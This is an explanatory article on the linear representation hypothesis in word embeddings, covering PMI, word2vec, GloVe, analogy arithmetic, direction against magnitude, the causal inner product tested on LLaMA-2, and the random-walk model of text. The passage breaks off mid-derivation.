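# The linear representation hypothesis in word embeddings: directions, mixtures and magnitudes

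## Word vectors and the claim that concepts are directions

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long. You can picture the vector as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension for each number. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, using only which words appear near which others, without a dictionary or grammar. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Engineers have used these vectors in search, translation and speech recognition because what a program learns about *dog* then partly carries over to *cat*.

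In 2013 researchers reported a regularity in word vectors that nobody had trained for. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman* gives roughly the same result as subtracting *king* from *queen*. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that concepts such as gender, plurality or tense appear in the space as linear structure, which can be found by adding, subtracting and rescaling vectors. People now make the same claim about the internal states of language models, but they disagree about whether it concerns only a vector's direction or also its length.

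### From counts to vectors

Word vectors are built from counts of which words occur near each other. At each word in the corpus, a program records the neighbours that fall within a window of a set number of words on each side. In "the old king wore a heavy crown", a window of two around *king* takes in *the*, *old*, *wore* and *a*. Including *crown* would require a window of four. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, Lisa Lee's 2015 Princeton undergraduate thesis, gives five to ten words on each side as typical, though some well-known experiments use two. The counts form a very large table with one row for each word and one column for each possible neighbour, and each cell holds the number of times the two occurred together.

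Raw counts mostly show which words are common. Nearly everything occurs next to *the*. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often chance alone would put them together:

PMI(w, w') = log [ p(w, w') / (p(w) p(w')) ]

Here p(w, w') is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of w and w', and p(w) and p(w') are the shares that contain each word. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, with w as the central word in 1,000 of them and w' as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 joint occurrences. If the corpus contains 40, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is log 20, about 3.0. Two joint occurrences would give a PMI of 0, and fewer would give a negative number. With none, the PMI would be log 0, which is minus infinity, so a common fix is to replace every negative value with zero.

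Each row of the PMI table is already a vector for its word, but a very long one. In the English Wikipedia text that Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg used, each row would have 189,533 entries. Practitioners look for a much shorter vector v_w for each word, chosen so that the inner product of two word vectors (multiply them entry by entry, then add up the results) is near the PMI of the two words. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) note that about 300 dimensions are enough for a loose fit, which is odd because the definition of PMI gives no reason to expect such a large table to compress so well. Their explanation treats text as generated by a random walk through topics.

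The two best-known methods never build the PMI table. One is word2vec, a software package from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. Computing an exact probability for each neighbour would mean summing over the whole vocabulary at every step, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced the task with an easier one, negative sampling. For each pair that really occurs in the text, the program draws k random words as fake neighbours and adjusts the vectors so that the inner product is high for the real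 pair and low for the fake ones. In the paper's experiments, values of k from 5 to 20 were useful for small corpora, and values as low as 2 to 5 for large ones.

GloVe, from Stanford, starts from the full table of co-occurrence counts. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) motivates the method with the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. A ratio far from 1 therefore marks a word that helps distinguish ice from steam. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the method is designed to encode the ratio in the difference between two word vectors. It fits the vectors by least squares so that the inner product of a word vector and a neighbour vector,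 plus one adjustable constant for each of the two words, approximates the logarithm of their joint count. Errors on rare pairs get less weight. A pair that occurs once has a weight of about 0.03, a pair that occurs 100 times or more has the full weight of 1, and pairs that never occur are left out.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is also after PMI, without ever computing it. The argument is short. Write n(w,c) for the number of times word w occurs with neighbour c, n(w) and n(c) for their separate totals, N for the number of all pairs, and x for the inner product of the two vectors. The part of the training objective that depends on x is

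n(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (n(w) n(c) / N) · log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pulls x up for every real occurrence of the pair. The second pushes it down for every time the same pair is expected among the random fakes. The two balance when e^x equals n(w,c) divided by k · n(w) n(c) / N, and taking logarithms gives

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

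In the example above, with k = 5, there are 40 real occurrences against 10 expected fakes, so x settles at log 4, or about 1.4.

The derivation assumes that every inner product can take its ideal value independently of the others, which requires vectors with a great many dimensions. With a few hundred dimensions, the inner products can't all reach their ideal values, and the training objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. At k = 5, Levy and Goldberg's trained vectors of 500 dimensions missed the best possible value of the objective by 36%, and vectors of 1,000 dimensions missed it by about 7%. Word2vec as people use it therefore only roughly factorises the PMI table, although the result is exact in the idealised case.

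### Length, direction and cosine

Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Take the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (5, 0).

The length of a vector (also its norm or magnitude) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a = (3, 4) that is √(9 + 16) = 5, and b = (5, 0) also has length 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives its direction, a vector of length 1: (0.6, 0.8) for a and (1, 0) for b. The inner product of a and b is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. For vectors of fixed length, the inner product grows as their directions get closer, but a positive inner product also grows when either vector gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by both lengths, which gives 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6 for a and b. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

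Doubling b to (10, 0) raises its length from 5 to 10 and its inner product with a from 15 to 30, but its direction is still (1, 0) and its cosine with a is still 0.6. Multiplying a vector by any positive number leaves its direction and cosines unchanged, so anyone who works only with cosines will miss the change in length.

There are several ways to combine a and b into a third vector, and they differ in which weights they permit.

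| Combination | Permitted weights | Example | Points within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | any numbers | 2a − b = (1, 8) | the whole plane |
| Non-negative | zero or more | 2a + b = (11, 8) | the wedge between the two arrows |
| Convex | zero or more, summing to 1 | 0.6a + 0.4b = (3.8, 2.4) | the straight line from the tip of a to the tip of b |

A convex combination is a weighted average. The one in the table has a length of about 4.5. It is shorter than either a or b because averaging two equally long vectors that point in different directions always produces a shorter vector.

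Doubling (3.8, 2.4) gives (7.6, 4.8), which is 1.2a + 0.8b. The weights now sum to 2, so this is no longer a weighted average of a and b, but it points in the same direction. Every point in the wedge except the origin can be rescaled to lie on the line between the two tips. Cosines therefore cannot distinguish a weighted average from any other non-negative mixture, and one has to measure lengths to tell them apart.

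### King minus man plus woman

The best-known evidence for linear structure comes from analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". If the step from *man* to *woman* is the same as the step from *king* to the missing word, then v_king − v_man + v_woman should be near the answer's vector. It tends to be near the vector for *queen*. In another example, from Mikolov and colleagues, v_Madrid − v_Spain + v_France is nearest to the vector for *Paris*.

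"Near" needs a definition, since the sum almost never hits a word vector exactly. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, set out the usual rule. For a question "a is to b as c is to what?", the answer is the word d that maximises

cos(v_d, v_c − v_a + v_b)

over the whole vocabulary with a, b and c themselves left out. (Leaving them out has consequences for how much a correct answer shows.) In Mikolov's experiments every word vector had been rescaled to length 1 beforehand. In that case the rule ranks words in the same order as

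cos(v_d, v_c) − cos(v_d, v_a) + cos(v_d, v_b)

so the search is for a word that resembles *king* and *woman* and does not resemble *man*. With unit vectors it is also the same as looking for the smallest distance between v_d and the computed point, as Lee shows in her thesis.

The rule ignores the lengths of the word vectors, first in the rescaling and then in the cosine, but it keeps the length of the step. Adding half of v_woman − v_man to v_king gives a sum that points in a different direction, and the nearest word may well be different too. Levy and Goldberg tried a purely directional test, which also ignores the length of the step. It selects the word d whose difference from c points the same way as the difference of b from a, however far d is from c. On the standard Google set of analogy questions, accuracy fell from 62.7% under the usual rule to 14.5%. They attribute the drop to the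 many words that lie in a roughly feminine direction from *king* but aren't close to royalty. The directional rule did better than the usual one, 44.8% against 38.5%, on another test where the candidate word pairs came with the question and were already close in meaning.

This means that the famous arithmetic uses more than a direction, even though people usually cite it as evidence for directions. Gender may still be a direction. The direction was good enough to rank sensible candidates, but it could not be expected to pick one word out of 189,533 without a further condition on distance.

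### Two readings of the hypothesis

On the first reading, a concept is a direction. Gender, for example, is the direction of the arrow from *man* to *woman*, and any positive multiple of that arrow represents the same concept. How far a word lies along the direction may show how strongly the concept applies to it, but the concept itself has no size. Arora and colleagues take this view when they write that a simple relation such as masculine against feminine corresponds approximately to a single direction in space, a pattern they label "relations = lines".

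The second reading makes a concept a vector with a definite length. The difference matters most for ambiguous words. If somebody had labelled every use of *bank* in the corpus as financial or riverside, each sense would have had its own vector. On this reading, those two sense vectors are particular points, and the vector of *bank* is a weighted average of them, so it lies on the line between them. If senses were only directions, they would determine the wedge that *bank* lies in, but not a particular line within it.

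*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) states the hypothesis more formally. It assigns to each feature of a text a number z_i, for how strongly the feature is present, and a fixed "representation vector" a_i. A linear representation of the text is then the sum of the terms z_i a_i. Halving a_i and doubling z_i leaves this sum unchanged, so the lengths of the a_i mean nothing until the units of the z_i are fixed. The second reading therefore has to add a rule that fixes those units, because without one the claim that a concept has a magnitude is close to empty. For ambiguous words, a natural rule is to make the weight of a sense a definite function of how often the word carries that sense, which fixes the lengths of the sense vectors.

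The same paper separates the claim that a representation is a sum of feature vectors from the claim that a linear measurement can recover each feature from that sum. The first does not guarantee the second. Three feature vectors in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a measurement along one can also pick up the others. Word embeddings have the same problem because they have to fit far more than 300 concepts into 300 dimensions.

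### Where the phrase comes from

Pennington and colleagues wrote in 2014 about the properties a model needs to produce linear directions of meaning, before the idea had its current name. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" had already appeared in other fields, for other ideas. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where the hypothesis was that people hold numerical samples in mind along an imaginary number line. A 2001 paper on animal cognition used the phrase for the ordering of stimuli along a line. A 2007 paper on classification used "non-linear representation hypothesis" for categories that no straight boundary can separate.

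The present use of the phrase goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied very small neural networks. They wrote that they often think of networks as having features of the input represented as directions in activation space (the space of a network's internal states). They put the phrase in quotation marks, as a label for this view, which they thought both experiments and theory supported. They also called it very unclear what carries over from the toy networks to real ones.

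The term spread quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that use it and found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. The three early papers bring the total to 612. The count includes only papers that use the term, so it leaves out most of the work on word embeddings from the 2010s, which studied the same structure under names such as "linguistic regularities".

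It is also a poor measure of how many people tested the claim. By the survey's classification, a large share of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. This is partly because the common formulation is hard to test. The strong version, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that networks represent *some* features as directions, because it doesn't specify which ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. The location is easy to specify for word embeddings, because each word has only one vector. The survey's proposed definition still leaves open whether a concept has a magnitude of its own. It requires that a linear formula can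 read the feature off the vector, and such a formula can exist whether or not the concept has a magnitude.

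## The case that a concept is a direction

The claim that a relation such as gender has a direction goes back to *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. Their word vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a program that reads text word by word and predicts what comes next. Word pairs in the same relation seemed to differ by about the same vector, so they wrote a test of 8,000 questions on the grammar of adjectives, nouns and verbs, such as "*year* is to *years* as *law* is to what?". They answered almost 40% correctly using vector arithmetic, whereas random guesses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would almost never be right. Arora and colleagues got 57% on the same questions with vectors from each of two later methods, GloVe and skip-gram.

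Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also used the arithmetic to rank word pairs by how well they illustrate a given relation, and did better than the best earlier systems. Levy and Goldberg's purely directional rule later beat the usual rule on this kind of test.

The argument from these scores to a direction is roughly as follows. The vector for *king* has to reflect that kings are royal, human and male. The vector for *queen* has to reflect the first two as well, so subtracting one vector from the other removes them. Likewise, subtracting *actor* from *actress* removes what the two words share about acting. If the differences point the same way for these and all other such pairs, the only thing the pairs have in common is a difference in gender, and it is natural to take that shared direction as the representation of gender.

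The claim that a concept is a direction requires differences between word pairs to be parallel, but not equal. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, separates this claim from a stronger one. It calls a representation "additively linear" if changing a concept from one value to another always adds the same fixed vector, whatever else the input contains. Suppose the step from *man* to *woman* is (3, 4) and the step from *king* to *queen* is (6, 8). The two steps have the same direction, but adding (3, 4) to *king* gets only halfway to *queen*. If another word is nearer to that point, the analogy fails even though gender has a consistent direction. Concepts can therefore be directions even if a fair number of analogies fail.

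### Measuring the difference vectors

Analogy scores test for directions only indirectly, and Levy and Goldberg had questioned whether they were real. Arora and colleagues therefore examined the difference vectors themselves. For each of the 14 relations in the Google analogy test, they computed v_a − v_b for every word pair and looked for the direction that best fits these differences. This direction is the first singular vector, the unit vector that maximizes the sum of its squared inner products with the differences. The second singular vector is the best fit among directions perpendicular to the first.

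The cosine between a difference vector and the first singular vector averaged 0.51 over all relations, 0.58 for relations of meaning and 0.46 for those of grammar. The averages for individual relations ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The average cosine with the second singular vector was 0.035. GloVe and word2vec vectors gave similar results. Arora and colleagues concluded that the first singular vector is the direction of the relation and that the other components are like random noise, as their theory of why relations form lines predicts.

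A cosine of 0.51 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees, which is far from parallel, and only about a quarter of a typical difference vector's squared length lies along the shared direction. But two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so the much larger cosines found in relation after relation are good evidence for a shared component.

The evidence that the rest is noise is much weaker, because 0.035 is an average of cosines that can be positive or negative. Four pairs with cosines of 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3 average zero, although each has a sizeable component along the line. Something like this seems to have happened, because the standard deviations for the second singular vector range from 0.20 to 0.30, while the means are between 0.00 and 0.09.

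The average squared cosine measures how large a component typically is, and it equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. For one relation, the cosines with the first singular vector are 0.52 ± 0.08, which gives an average squared cosine of about 0.28. The cosines with the second are 0.05 ± 0.30, which gives about 0.09. The second direction therefore accounts for a third as much squared length as the first, while squaring the means alone would give only about 1% as much.

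A mean near zero along the second singular vector was also almost guaranteed in advance. The method constructs the two vectors so that multiplying each pair's component along the first by its component along the second, then adding up the products, always gives zero. Here the components along the first are all positive and similar in size, so the components along the second must roughly cancel out.

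The noise reading is still possible. If each difference were one shared vector plus random noise in 300 dimensions, the strongest leftover direction among 20 to 30 pairs would have cosines of about 0.2 in size by chance. The reported spreads are at or somewhat above that level. Some relations may have a further pattern (capital cities might also differ by world region, for instance), but a table of means and deviations isn't enough to tell.

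### A solver that learns the direction

If a relation has a direction, the difference between the vectors of a single word pair is a poor estimate of it, because that difference also reflects whatever is peculiar to those two words. Pooling many pairs should give a better estimate and better answers. Arora and colleagues tested this with a solver that collects the difference vectors of all word pairs in the Google questions and sorts them into k clusters without using relation labels. For a question that starts with a and b, the solver replaces v_a − v_b with the first singular vector of the cluster that contains the pair, then searches for the answer as before.

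They call this cheating, since it works only because the test has many questions about each relation. They also built a version that uses a single question. It takes the 300 nearest neighbours of a and the 300 nearest neighbours of b, finds the k pairs among them whose differences have the highest cosines with v_a − v_b, and estimates the direction from those pairs. The table shows accuracies on the Google test, with k = 30 for both solvers. CBOW is the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the words around it.

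| Step used in the analogy | Arora and colleagues' vectors | GloVe | CBOW | Skip-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of the two given words | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Direction learned from the other questions | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Direction learned from neighbouring words | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The gain depends on the number of clusters. With Arora and colleagues' own vectors, accuracy was 0.74 with 20 clusters and 0.76 with 40, so 0.79 is the best of three settings. But accuracy rose in all three settings and for all four kinds of vector. This rise is probably the paper's best evidence that a concept is a direction. The solver discards everything particular to the pair in the question, which should have lowered accuracy if that material helped to find the answer. The result doesn't show whether the concept has a length, because the solver still adds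 a step of some length to a word vector.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Parallel differences are only one of the things people call a linear representation. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalls that he set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true but soon gave that up to work out what it meant. He found three ideas in the literature with no obvious connection. The first is Mikolov's parallel differences. The second is that a linear formula, called a linear probe, can use a language model's internal state to predict a property of its output, such as whether it will be in English or French. The third is that adding a suitable vector, called a steering vector, to the internal state changes one property of the output without changing the others.

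Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call these the subspace, measurement and intervention notions, and prove that they are connected. Their setting is the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, called the unembedding vector. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

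exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where the dot stands for the inner product. Of all the vectors in a language model, the unembedding vectors are perhaps the most like word embeddings, since each word has exactly one and it doesn't change with the context.

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that one can change in isolation. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, as in male⇒female. They specify a concept with "counterfactual pairs", which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as (*man*, *woman*) and (*king*, *queen*). Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can change freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi*, *reine*. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't change to both French and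 Russian at once.

The definition of a direction then uses a cone:

Cone(v) = {αv : α > 0}

Cone(v) is the set of all positive multiples of a vector v, which form a ray from the origin. A vector γ̄ represents a concept if the difference γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) lies in Cone(γ̄) for every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁). If (3, 4) represents male⇒female, its cone contains (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) but not (−3, −4), which would represent female⇒male. The definition therefore fixes the sign of γ̄ but not its length.

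The link to measurement takes two lines. Suppose the next word must be either *king* or *queen*. In the ratio of their probabilities the normalising sum cancels, which leaves

log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ̄

The first step uses only the formula for the probabilities, and the second uses the definition of the cone. So the direction γ̄ is itself a linear probe for gender, and the same probe works for every pair, with only α changing. The derivation also holds in Arora and colleagues' model of text, which gives words probabilities by the same formula, with a hidden topic vector in place of λ(x).

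The number α sets the length of the difference vector. In a context where λ(x) · γ̄ = 0.5, an α of 2 for *king* and *queen* gives a log ratio of 1, which makes *queen* about 2.7 times as likely as *king*. If α is 4 for *roi* and *reine*, *reine* is about 7.4 times as likely as *roi* in the same context. The length therefore affects how sharply the model separates two particular words, and Park and colleagues treat it as a property of the pair.

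If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on examples to recognise French might partly learn to recognise men. γ̄ avoids this problem because the counterfactual pairs for French hold gender fixed, so their differences don't contain that correlation. *Do vision models know that three is three?* also warns that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a consistent direction along which one can change the concept.

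Intervening on a concept requires a direction in the space of contexts. Park and colleagues define it by pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", where moving from one to the other changes the probabilities for gender but not for any separable concept. This direction, λ̄, has a positive inner product with the γ̄ of its own concept and an inner product of zero with the γ̄ of every separable concept. Adding cλ̄ to the context vector changes the log ratio of *queen* to *king* by αc λ̄ · γ̄, which grows with c. For a separable concept such as capitalisation, the corresponding term is zero, so the ratio of *King* to *king* does not change.

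### The causal inner product

The directions γ̄ and λ̄ belong to different spaces, and comparing concepts by cosine requires an inner product, which training does not determine. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10. Every λ(x) · γ(y) stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But two concept vectors at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Any invertible linear map of the unembedding vectors has a matching map of the context vectors that cancels it in this way. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to another or to trust ordinary cosines.

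Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that causally separable concepts be at right angles, and they call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space, this inner product links the two spaces by λ̄ = Mγ̄, where M is its matrix. A direction γ̄ found from word pairs can then be converted into a steering vector λ̄ without having to find sentences that differ in only one concept.

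To find M without a complete list of concepts, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The covariance matrix records how widely the vectors spread in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together, and using its inverse shrinks the directions with a wide spread. It undoes the stretching in the example. A coordinate that is 10 times larger has a variance 100 times larger, and dividing by the variance restores the old inner products.

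Requiring separable concepts to be at right angles does not determine their lengths. In d dimensions, the formula therefore has d free numbers, which are the squared lengths of d mutually separable concepts. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use the values that make the formula simplest.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs that covers relations such as verb forms, plurals, gender and capitals. Four were pairs of languages, and one was the step from a common word to a rarer synonym, such as *bad* to *terrible*. They used only words that form a single token,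 which excluded *princess*. The number of pairs per concept ranged from 4, for pronouns and their possessives, to 63, for plurals, and gender had 11.

For each pair, Park and colleagues estimated the concept's direction as the mean difference of all the other pairs, then projected the held-out pair's difference onto it. This is a stricter test than Arora and colleagues', which compared singular vectors with the same differences used to fit them. For comparison, Park and colleagues also projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lay clearly further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with 13 pairs such as *bus* and *seats*. It doesn't appear to have a direction, which is unsurprising because different things have different kinds of parts.

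Comparison with random pairs is a weak test, though. The definition requires all of a concept's differences to lie on one ray, and the test shows only that they align with it more than differences between random pairs do. The histograms also show projections, which grow with a difference's length as well as its alignment, so they don't give the angles. Some concepts have only 4 or 5 pairs, so a few well-chosen words could account for much of their advantage over random pairs.

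Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles. The exceptions formed sensible groups, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals while German capitalises all nouns. Ordinary cosines gave almost the same results in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues, although the frequent⇒infrequent direction overlapped with many concepts it should be separable from. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning, but the causal inner product did. Right angles may be weak evidence in 4,096 dimensions, since Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random concepts are nearly at right angles.

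The tests of measurement and intervention are more direct. To test measurement, Park and colleagues applied the French⇒Spanish direction, which they had computed from word pairs alone, to a few hundred passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. It separated the two languages, while the gender direction did not. To test intervention, they took 15 openings that the model would continue with *king* and added increasing multiples of the gender vector to the context's embedding. The log of the probability ratio of *queen* to *king* rose, while that of *King* to *king* hardly changed.

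After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was *king*. Adding 0.1 times the direction changed it to *Queen*, and 0.2 changed it to *queen*. At 0.3, *king* was no longer in the top five. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", *queen* did not come first until 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", *woman* came first at 0.3 and 0.4, followed by *queen*. The same direction shifted the output toward female words each time, but the multiple needed differed between openings, and the experimenter has to choose it.

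All of this concerns the final layer. A language model computes its answer in a stack of layers, and λ(x) is the state after the last one, just before the inner products with the unembedding vectors. The proofs depend on that position, and Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One broad study of properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy in a 28-layer model found that probes and steering vectors worked best at the 15th layer.

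Probes, steering and unsupervised searches provide plenty of evidence for directions in the middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes this evidence as support for the weaker claim that *some* concepts are linear, and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The theory of the causal inner product doesn't explain this evidence, but it is better justified for fixed word vectors, which have no middle layers.

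### Why length drops out

People who take a concept to be a direction have several reasons for ignoring its length, and the reasons aren't equally good.

One reason for treating a concept as a direction is habit. Arora and colleagues check the difference vectors using cosines, as analogy solvers do. Cosines ignore length, so the success of this check isn't evidence that length doesn't matter.

The free choice of scale is a better reason to treat a concept as a direction. Arora and colleagues note that their model stays the same if one multiplies all topic vectors by a number s and divides all word vectors by s. This rescaling changes the lengths of word vectors but not their ratios, so a vector twice as long as another stays twice as long. The stretching that Park and colleagues consider can also change the ratio between the lengths of two vectors that point in different directions. But if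 one gender difference is twice as long as another parallel to it, it remains so after any linear map.

The freedom to rescale word vectors also depends on how they were trained. Skip-gram and GloVe give each word two vectors, and shrinking one set can cancel the effect of stretching the other. Arora and colleagues' training method uses a single vector per word and fits the squared length of v_w + v_w' to the logarithm of a count. Stretching these vectors would spoil the fit, so the data determine their lengths. An argument that works for language models because their scale is free therefore doesn't automatically apply to these embeddings.

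The most persuasive reason to treat a concept as a direction is that a difference between two words has no natural unit. The arrows from *man* to *woman*, from *king* to *queen* and from *actor* to *actress* have different lengths, and it's hard to see why any one of them should be the length of gender. Their average depends on which pairs someone chose. There is also no obvious quantity for the length to measure, since the concept is a switch between two values. Amounts belong to particular inputs, which can be more or less feminine or French. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the state of a language model this way, as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of directions.

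This last argument is about contrasts, in which one word replaces another. It doesn't cover the senses of an ambiguous word such as *bank*, where the frequency of each sense could serve as a unit.

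## The random-walk model of text and what it derives

The frequency of a sense can serve as a unit of length only if frequency is related to vector length. Arora and colleagues derived such a relation from a model of how text is generated. The model is crude, since it has no grammar and makes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" about equally likely. But it is simple enough that we can calculate from the word vectors how often each word occurs and how often two words occur together.

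### A topic that drifts

At any point a text is about something. The model represents this by a discourse vector c, an arrow of length 1 in the same space as the word vectors. Every word w has a fixed vector v_w, and the probability that w comes next is

p(w | c) = exp(⟨c, v_w⟩) / Z_c

where ⟨c, v_w⟩ is the inner product and Z_c, the partition function, is the sum of exp(⟨c, v_w⟩) over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If c points toward football, the inner product might be 3 for *goal* and 0 for *enzyme*, and *goal* is then e³, or about 20, times as likely to come next.

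After each word, c takes a small random step. Neighbouring words therefore come from almost the same c, so words with similar vectors appear together. *word embeddings 2* (2016), a blog post about the model, suggests that this correlation weakens after about 100 words. The model also allows occasional big jumps, such as when one article ends and another begins, because they hardly affect the counts of neighbouring words. Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton used the same formula for word probabilities in 2007, without the walk.

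Tengyu Ma, a co-author of the paper, points out in lecture slides that rotating all the word and discourse vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so only lengths and angles can matter.

Arora and colleagues also need some assumptions about the vectors and the walk. They suppose that each word vector has the form

v_w = s · g

where g is a random vector whose d entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a random scale. The length of g is always close to √d, so s determines how long v_w is, while g determines its direction.

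The vectors have to vary in length because word frequencies vary. A few words make up much of any text and most words are rare, and the formula for p(w | c) couldn't produce this pattern if all the vectors were equally long. The average of s should be a moderate constant, because a much larger average would limit each topic to a handful of words and a much smaller one would make every topic use all words about equally. There is also an upper limit on s, κ, which the paper suggests thinking of as about 5. This limit allows the most common word to be up to e^12.5, or about 270,000, times as common as the rarest, according to the frequency formula derived below.

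Because the word vectors point in random directions, they are isotropic, meaning that they have no preferred direction. The proof uses isotropy to show that Z_c is about the same for every topic. Vectors can spread evenly over all directions only if the dimension d is much smaller than the vocabulary size n. The theory therefore requires low dimension, which in earlier accounts was a practical convenience.

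*word embeddings 2* acknowledges that linguists find isotropy counterintuitive because they are used to fine-grained structure in word meanings. But the proofs need only a weaker assumption, that Z_c is nearly constant for almost all c and that the table of word vectors resembles a random table in its overall spread. Words for animals can still cluster together, as long as the vocabulary as a whole is not strongly skewed toward any direction.

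Over a long text, c must visit all parts of the sphere equally often, which makes it possible to average over topics without knowing which ones the text was about. Each step of the walk must also be at most ε₂/√d long, for some small ε₂. Word vectors have lengths of order √d, so a step of this size changes an inner product ⟨c, v_w⟩ by only about ε₂.

### From the walk to word counts

Z_c is the main obstacle to calculation, because it is a sum over the whole vocabulary and could be different for every topic. Isotropy removes this problem because, for a fixed c and a word with scale s, ⟨c, v_w⟩ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², whichever way c points. The average of exp(⟨c, v_w⟩) for such a word is therefore exp(s²/2). Summing over the vocabulary, the expected value of Z_c is n times the average of exp(s²/2) over s, which doesn't depend on c.

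The actual value for a given topic varies around this expectation, and the relative variation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as it does for any sum of many independent terms. Proving this takes some care because the exponential of a normally distributed number is occasionally enormous, and the standard inequalities for sums don't cover such extremes. Ma describes a proof that cuts the inner products off at about log n, applies a standard inequality to the resulting sum, and shows separately that hardly any word's inner product exceeds the cutoff.

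This result holds in the limit of very large vocabularies. The proof bounds the variance of Z_c by n times exp(8κ²), and for κ = 5 the exponential factor is e^200. This bound is too loose to guarantee that Z_c is nearly constant for a real vocabulary, so that has to be checked by measurement.

Now take two neighbouring words w and w', which come from consecutive discourse vectors c and c'. Their joint probability is the average, over all places the walk might be, of

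[exp(⟨v_w, c⟩) / Z_c] · [exp(⟨v_w', c'⟩) / Z_c']

Replace both partition functions by the same constant Z. Then replace c' by c, which changes the result by a factor within about ε₂ of 1. The two exponentials now combine, and what remains is

p(w, w') ≈ (1/Z²) · average over c of exp(⟨v_w + v_w', c⟩)

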